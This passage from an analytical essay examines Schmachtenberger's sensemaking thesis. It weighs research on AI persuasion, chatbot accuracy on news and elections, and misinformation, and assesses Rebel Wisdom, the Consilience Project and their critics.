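The researchers then coached the debaters and made the AI write short messages at human speed, and its advantage disappeared. It had been winning by volume. Its replies had averaged 294 words and begun almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Human campaigners cannot match the AI's rate. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

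All these participants were paid, but people outside a study can end the conversation whenever they like. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues called this a critical bottleneck, because the long, fact-heavy conversations that work best may be the ones people are least willing to have.

The same skill can correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then had GPT-4 argue against it for three rounds. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and judged all but one true. There are plenty of facts to use against a false theory, but an AI assigned a side in a policy dispute may run short of them.

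*Just the Facts* (2026) reports variations on that experiment. The effect survived when participants knew that the AI was trying to persuade them, when its replies were half as long, and when a single tailored message replaced the conversation. It shrank substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or evidence. This is some evidence against the idea of protector memes, since people who supposedly resist all questioning changed their minds when the AI answered their particular reasons. But Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite other experiments showing that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

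### AI as a source of information

Most people ask chatbots for information rather than a debate. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of answers. The most common was poor sourcing, which affected 31 per cent of all answers and 72 per cent of Gemini's.

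The 45 per cent can include correct answers that credit the wrong source, so it is not an error rate. The judges also work for organisations that compete with chatbots for an audience. The answers had been improving. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, 51 per cent of answers to BBC questions had significant problems in a BBC study published in February 2025, compared with 37 per cent in the EBU's study.

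Answers about how to vote are easier to mark, since a registration deadline is either right or wrong. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, published before the 2026 US midterms, report a test of seven chatbots on real queries from Google's autocomplete. In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. Questions in Spanish got no usable answer 32 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the same questions in English.

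McQue (2026) covered the test for the American broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been off. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the interface with the ordinary website and found similar results, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

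Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a much higher figure from an earlier audit, in which the company Forum AI found factual errors in nearly 36 per cent of four chatbots' answers about elections. The two audits used different questions and chatbots, so the gap between them does not show whether accuracy improved over the summer.

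None of these audits shows that chatbots leave people worse informed, because that depends on where people would otherwise have looked. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false stories about three quarters of the time. Mike Caulfield, who studies how people check information online, said a teacher "would be ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine.

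Chatbots also repeat errors that people have already failed to catch. In October 2026 the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted to making up survey data. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) found that the firm's figures had entered AI answers about 15 midterm races. This is much like the information pollution Schmachtenberger describes. But several poll aggregators, including the *New York Times*, had also picked up the numbers, and one of them, FiftyPlusOne, exposed the firm after examining its raw data.

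### Is public understanding getting worse?

In 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked AI-powered misinformation as the most severe global threat of the next two years, ahead of war. *Misleading Panic over Misinformation*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes government limits on speech, cites this ranking as an example of an exaggerated fear.

*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research and rejected three common beliefs: that the average person sees a lot of false or inflammatory content, that algorithms are mostly to blame for it, and that social media is a primary cause of problems such as polarisation. It found that most exposure occurs among a small group who seek out such material. David Rothschild, who co-wrote the review, said in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024)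 that people who visit YouTube for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites are "very, very rare".

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) extended the argument to AI in *Misinformation Reloaded?* They reasoned that a larger supply of falsehoods should change little, because people already have access to more than they care to read. They also expected that neither better quality nor personal tailoring would make much difference. The later persuasion experiments support the claim about tailoring but fit less well with the claim about quality, since a chatbot that responds to people persuades them far better than a written message does.

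The extremism researcher J. M. Berger (2024) replied to the sceptical review by Budak and colleagues that it refutes only "three very specific claims". Berger is right that the review does not rule out other harms, and one of them closely fits Schmachtenberger's thesis. *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) estimated how 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines affected Americans' willingness to be vaccinated. It combined experiments on 18,725 people with data on how many Facebook users had seen each link. Duncan Watts had also worked on the sceptical review.

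Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more damage per view, but few people saw them. Unflagged stories that encouraged doubt did an estimated 46 times as much damage in total. Many came from mainstream newspapers and described rare deaths after vaccination. Such stories can be accurate and still give a misleading picture of the vaccine's risks, so they fail Schmachtenberger's test of representativeness. Most of the sceptics' evidence counts only false stories and so misses this kind of harm. The estimate is limited because it relies on intentions predicted from reactions in an experiment, not on who actually got vaccinated.

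Public information was unreliable long before feeds and chatbots. In *The True History of Fake News* (2017), the historian Robert Darnton traces invented news back to Procopius, who smeared the emperor Justinian in the sixth century. He also describes canards, printed sheets of false stories that were hawked in the streets of Paris for about two hundred years. Schmachtenberger accepts that deception is ancient, and these examples do not rule out that the problem has grown.

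Showing that public understanding has declined requires asking the same questions over many years. In *Have Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Increased over Time?*, Uscinski and colleagues (2022) compared American surveys on 46 conspiracy theories, with some surveys going back half a century, and found no systematic increase in belief. The Pew Research Center reported in 2007 that Americans' knowledge of current affairs was about the same as in 1989, despite cable news and the internet. Hostility between the US parties has grown, by about 0.6 degrees a year according to Stray and colleagues, but the rise began decades before social media.

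These series cover a few kinds of knowledge, mostly in one country, and end before chatbots became popular. They still count against the claim of a general decline, and Schmachtenberger's supporters have no comparable series showing a decline.

### Why small averages don't settle the matter

Supporters and critics both tend to read too much into small average effects. Suppose a feed moves one adult in a hundred by 50 points on a 100-point scale and doesn't affect anyone else. The average shift would be half a point, too small for most of these experiments to detect. But in a country with 250 million adults, 2.5 million would have changed their minds drastically.

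Most feed experiments also change what one person sees while everybody else's feed stays the same. If ranking rewards angry posts, politicians and journalists learn to write angrier ones, and people with chronological feeds read those too. Both groups then experience the same angrier politics, so comparing them doesn't measure that effect. Milli and colleagues raise this problem with the Meta results, and Stray and colleagues expect that changing a whole platform would have a larger effect than their extension did.

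Effects that the experiments didn't measure could also make the harm smaller. Rival campaigns may cancel each other out, and most of the persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in 2025 had faded within a month. If people treat every null result as a sign of hidden damage to society, the thesis can't be tested.

A better test would change the feed ranking for whole towns or countries at different times, and measure what people know as well as how they feel about the other party. Only the platforms could run this test, and *Misinformed about misinformation*, a commentary in a Harvard journal, reports that they are sharing less data with researchers.

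## Attempts to repair sensemaking, and their critics

Schmachtenberger has proposed remedies for the problems he describes and took part in two attempts to apply them. Rebel Wisdom taught people to reason and talk better until it closed in 2022, and the Consilience Project set out to publish without the usual commercial pressures.

### Four remedies

The first remedy is training. In Rebel Wisdom's 2019 talk, Schmachtenberger compares attention to a muscle that grows only under strain. Understanding a hard issue requires holding several partial views in mind at once, and he thinks people can learn to do this. People write to him wanting to found schools that produce polymaths like the inventor Buckminster Fuller, but he says bluntly that most of them have not made the effort to read Fuller's books.

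The muscle comparison is only partly right. Psychologists who test brain-training programmes have mostly found that people get better at the tasks they practise and at little else. Someone who studies vaccines for a year will judge claims about vaccines better, but perhaps not claims about inflation.

He also suggests forming groups whose members commit to neither lying nor withholding information, starting with a few people because this takes a lot of trust. But the rule only makes people truthful, in his sense of saying what they believe. Members can still agree on something false, and their closeness can make it harder to point out the mistake.

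His third piece of advice is to stop adding small distortions. By his theory this should be hard to sustain, because an honest advertiser is like the fish farmer who runs a filter while the others pollute. The advice is easiest to follow among friends, where information was already fairly reliable.

All of this leaves the incentives in place. Schmachtenberger wants to remove them through new institutions, in what he calls a "post game theoretic world" where nobody gains by misleading anyone. He considers this the answer to war as well. This is the only remedy that matches his diagnosis, but he doesn't say what the institutions would be, and his later idea of a third attractor adds few details.

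### Rebel Wisdom and the pandemic

Rebel Wisdom said the first film drew more than 125,000 views in a month. It also sold memberships and a course called Sensemaking 101, whose guest teachers included Schmachtenberger and the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke. The podcast Other Life, which offered its listeners a 10 per cent discount, described the course as eight weeks of work on judgment, thinking, speaking and relating to others.

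*The Sense-Making Web*, a sympathetic essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the wider scene, whose members practise mindfulness, alone and in groups, and "shadow-work", which means facing one's darker emotions. They assume that each side in a dispute has part of the truth, and they try to combine the parts. This can help people who disagree about values or have stopped listening to each other, but it works less well on a factual question where one side is wrong.

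Covid raised many questions of that kind. In 2021, Bret Weinstein, a biologist with a popular podcast, promoted the antiparasitic drug ivermectin for preventing and treating the disease. Large trials later found that it did not help patients. A listener who tried to combine Weinstein's view with his critics' would have concluded that the drug helped a little.

Rebel Wisdom devoted *The War on Sensemaking IV* (2020) to the pandemic and conspiracy theories. In its *Covid the Sensemaking Crisis*, the blogger BJ Campbell argued that social media had created "hive minds" that compete for attention.

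David Fuller, Rebel Wisdom's co-founder, came to focus on how the period had affected independent commentators. In *Beyond The COVID Culture Wars* (2022), an interview with ZDoggMD, an American doctor who makes videos, he discussed the rise of conspiracy narratives, which thrive in gaps left by mainstream coverage. He also discussed audience capture, in which a commentator leaves a newspaper or university to speak freely, but then depends on an audience that wants to hear particular things and gradually says more of them.

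Suppose a commentator has 2,000 members who each pay $10 a month, and 800 of them joined for videos criticising vaccines. If a video defending vaccines makes half of those 800 cancel, the commentator loses $4,000 a month, a fifth of the membership income. A salaried reporter who made the same argument would probably lose nothing.

Fuller was willing to criticise people he had admired. In *What Happened to Jordan Peterson?*, he wrote that Peterson, a Canadian psychologist with a huge online following, had become "more and more the caricature" presented in his worst press coverage. After Rebel Wisdom closed, Fuller argued in the Other Life interview *How the Intellectual Dark Web Ended with David Fuller* that "heterodoxy", or opposition to mainstream opinion, had exhausted itself. The interview also covers the decision to shut the company down and Covid's deep effect on public intellectual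 life.

Fuller's account supports Schmachtenberger's claim that incentives distort what people say, since audience capture affected commentators who had set out to escape the distortions of the mainstream. For the same reason, it weakens the case for the personal remedies. Rebel Wisdom was also subject to these incentives. The synopsis of its *War on Sensemaking V* calls the inability to make sense of the world "an existential problem" and then advertises the course, with a new cohort starting in a week.

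Selling a course is a reasonable way to pay for films, but it gives the seller a reason to make the problem sound urgent and the course sound effective. The company could have tested the course fairly cheaply by asking its students and people on a waiting list to judge the same hundred factual claims before and after the eight weeks.

### The Consilience Project

The fifth film also announced the Consilience Project, which began publishing in 2021. The Jim Rutt Show introduced it as part journalism and part education. According to Sloww's *Consilience Project 101*, a blogger's summary of the plans, it would publish social theory and promote groups already working on what it called a new cultural enlightenment. The project was meant to last five years, by which time enough other people would be doing the work to make it unnecessary.

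The Consilience Project published 18 articles in its first year, according to Sloww's *Consilience Project Synthesis*. *How to Mislead with Facts* explains how verified facts can support a false conclusion. Schmachtenberger made the same point about representativeness in his 2019 talk. *The Endgames of Bad Faith Communication* is about reversing a spiral of mistrust. The project later added long pieces on technology and the idea of progress.

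The Consilience Project's way of working was more original than its articles. Its *About the Project* promises no paywall, advertising or sale of readers' data. The project relies on donations, refuses money from anyone who wants to influence its content, and says it would rather shrink than compromise. This is the most practical use anyone has made of Schmachtenberger's theory, because it removes several of the incentives he blames. It doesn't remove all of them, since the project still has to please its donors.

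The project also publishes without naming individual authors, so that readers judge the argument and writers can be candid without risking their careers. But readers then can't check whether the author knows the subject or has a stake in it. This matters for an article on psychological warfare, for example, because the 2021 list of team members and advisers included a former director at the White House National Security Council, a chess grandmaster and the founder of a video software company.

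The same list included Fuller, Rutt, Liv Boeree and Nate Hagens, who have all interviewed Schmachtenberger or released films of him. Interviewers who are also advisers have less reason to press him. *The Sense-Making Web* treats this closeness as a strength because podcasters reach more people by appearing on each other's shows, and are polite because they want to be invited back. By the reasoning of the 2019 talk, these incentives are a good reason to discount their praise.

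The project says it no longer releases articles "at a regular cadence" but will publish from time to time. It gives no reason. *The Consilience Project*, a page in the Second Renaissance directory, dates the project's activity to 2021 and 2022, well short of five years. The project's parent organisation, the Civilization Research Institute, has continued. Its *Reality Check* (2025) argues that humanity's past successes at solving problems are no precedent for the catastrophic risks it now faces.

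The articles may have helped their readers, but long essays were unlikely to change public understanding, since even adding credible news to people's feeds did not measurably improve their knowledge.

### Is sensemaking too vague?

The best-known critics are the anthropologist Christopher Kavanagh and the psychologist Matthew Browne, who host *Decoding the Gurus*, a podcast about online thinkers with large followings. Their 2022 episode *Daniel Schmachtenberger, Jamie Wheal & Jordan Hall* examines a conversation of two hours and 40 minutes in which the three men discuss what sensemaking is. Rebel Wisdom released the conversation as a film, *Making Sense of Sensemaking*, and called the men "three of the world's foremost systems thinkers and futurists."

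Kavanagh and Browne object that nobody clearly defines sensemaking. They cite Hall's remark that no one can simply be told what it is, and compare defining it to "trying to staple a jellyfish to a wall". They call their own episode "sensemaking cubed" to mock the layers of abstraction, and they also mock some enthusiasts' confidence that an undefined concept will solve all of humanity's problems.

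Wheal accepted an invitation to reply on Decoding the Gurus. In *Guru Right to Reply with Jamie Wheal* (December 2022), he and the two hosts talked briefly about the film, then mostly about how people on social media and in universities had made sense of issues such as Covid. The hosts, who described their earlier coverage as "relatively scathing", said that they and Wheal saw the world differently but agreed on a number of things. The dispute continued after Rebel Wisdom ended, with Decoding the Gurus returning to sensemaking in September 2025 and Alexander Beiner, Rebel Wisdom's other founder, publishing a reply that November.

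The charge of vagueness applies more to Hall's remark than to Schmachtenberger, whose 2019 talk gave sensemaking a plain definition and three tests. But the definition is so plain that it covers most of what schools, newspapers and laboratories already do. Anyone who presents sensemaking as a new discipline must therefore show that it does some of this better, and the scene has produced little evidence that it does.

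Browne made a separate point about the financial rewards of telling people what they want to hear in Flux's interview *Low quality pundits are getting insanely rich* (2022). This point doesn't fit the Consilience Project well, since the project gave its work away. Kavanagh's later interview with Clearer Thinking (2026) raises the harder question for Schmachtenberger of how much false confidence people gain from hours of polished commentary without doing any of the underlying work.

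Schmachtenberger warns against this when he says that people who repeat ideas they have heard are not really thinking. But the warning comes in a long, fluent talk that moves from pesticides to the history of hell, and few listeners will check each part. For example, listeners could easily miss his errors about AlphaZero in the Hagens conversation, even though they were easy to check.

### Would cultural change come too late?

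On the Effective Altruism Forum, whose members try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, some writers doubt that the metacrisis is a useful idea. One objected that "crisis" suggests something new, although people have had trouble cooperating throughout history. Another asked for problems paired with specific solutions, good evidence and a way to tell whether the solution is working. Approval voting, which lets people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, meets that standard, but rethinking the idea of "the economy" does not.

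A defender replied that problems such as climate change, food supply and economic instability affect each other, so a project that looks effective in isolation can achieve little if the systems around it are failing. That is sometimes true, but it doesn't help decide what to do first. The same defender gave a better answer, specific enough to test, by naming trust as a shared bottleneck and Taiwan's experiments with online public consultation as the sort of work to support.

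A more serious objection is about timing. One writer thought that fixing society's incentives would be the top priority if advanced AI were a long way off, but expected it to arrive too soon for that. Reform is also circular, because fixing broken institutions takes working ones. The writer preferred to find the groups that still function well and help them grow.

The timing objection defeats the hope that a wiser culture will arrive before AI companies make many of their most important decisions. They will make those decisions within a few years, and teaching a generation to reason better takes decades. The objection doesn't rule out narrower institutional reforms such as independent audits, which can start within months. Small groups committed to candour could also have an effect quickly if their members ran laboratories or regulators, though Schmachtenberger aims his advice at ordinary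 listeners.

### Does distrust feed conspiracy belief?

The most serious worry is that Schmachtenberger makes his listeners easier to fool. He opens the 2019 talk by calling most news propaganda, and Rebel Wisdom advertised the sequel as a guide to surviving "where nothing can be trusted". People who accept that may stop listening to the sources that could correct them, and then believe whoever seems most sincere.

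His remarks on climate change show the problem. He says that most people who fervently believe in human-caused warming have never studied the data. They trust the United Nations or a foundation, or have heard the claim many times, and he calls this "not that different than believing a fundamentalist religion". He says much the same about vaccines and free markets. He objects that people are more certain than their evidence justifies. He doesn't deny the warming, and in the sequel he treats carbon dioxide as a real threat to coral.

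Schmachtenberger is right that most people who believe in climate change have not examined the data, but second-hand beliefs differ in how well other people have tested them. The physicist Richard Muller doubted the standard temperature records and set up a team to check them, partly with money from a foundation of the Koch family, whose fortune comes largely from oil. The team found the same warming, and in 2012 Muller concluded that people had caused almost all of it. By Schmachtenberger's reasoning about incentives, this result deserves extra trust. A hostile investigator can rarely test a religious doctrine in this way.

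Radiation from the Fukushima nuclear accident is another of his examples. He asks how many people would go out with a Geiger counter, given that the Japanese government, the power company and conspiracy theorists all have reasons to mislead. Volunteers with the group Safecast did, and published millions of readings. Researchers later found that these broadly matched a US government aerial survey. A listener who treats all sources as equally suspect would have no reason to look for such a check.

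If a yes-or-no question starts at even odds and five independent teams, each right 80 per cent of the time, all answer yes, the odds in favour rise to about 1,000 to 1 (five 4s multiplied together). If four of the teams merely repeated the first, the odds are only 4 to 1. If each team is no better than a coin toss, the odds stay even however many agree. Schmachtenberger's advice to ask where a claim came from helps listeners distinguish independent agreement from repetition, but his sweeping statements about untrustworthy sources push them towards treating every source as a coin toss and so losing the evidence that agreement can provide.

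In his defence, Schmachtenberger says of other people, "I don't want them to defer their sense making to me." He wants them to care more and think harder instead of giving up. He also includes conspiracy theorists among those who profit from misleading people, which separates him from commentators who attack every authority except themselves. It is unclear whether his audience notices the distinction, because nobody seems to have measured how the films affect belief in conspiracy theories.

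Schmachtenberger doesn't want people to defer to him or to anyone else. This advice is impossible to follow, because he also says the world's problems are too complex for one brain. He suggests finding other people who are earnestly trying to understand, but many conspiracy theorists are earnest too.

Relying on experts is reasonable when their mistakes are discovered and have consequences for them. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right. Drug researchers publish trials that rivals can criticise and regulators can inspect. Someone predicting world politics in 2050 gets no such correction, and a Nobel laureate in physics has no special authority on diet. An outsider can usually find out whether a claim falls within the expert's field, who paid for the work, and whether people with opposing interests reached the same result.

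These questions would have helped people during the pandemic. In early 2020, American health officials told the public not to wear masks, then reversed the advice in April. They had little direct evidence about the new virus and were worried about shortages for hospitals, so it was reasonable to doubt the advice. In the main trial of Pfizer's vaccine later that year, about 43,000 people were randomly assigned to the vaccine or a placebo, and there were 8 cases of Covid in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. Pfizer stood to make billions, but regulators examined the data and health services in other countries soon saw strong protection too, so someone who had doubted the mask advice could still reasonably have taken the vaccine.
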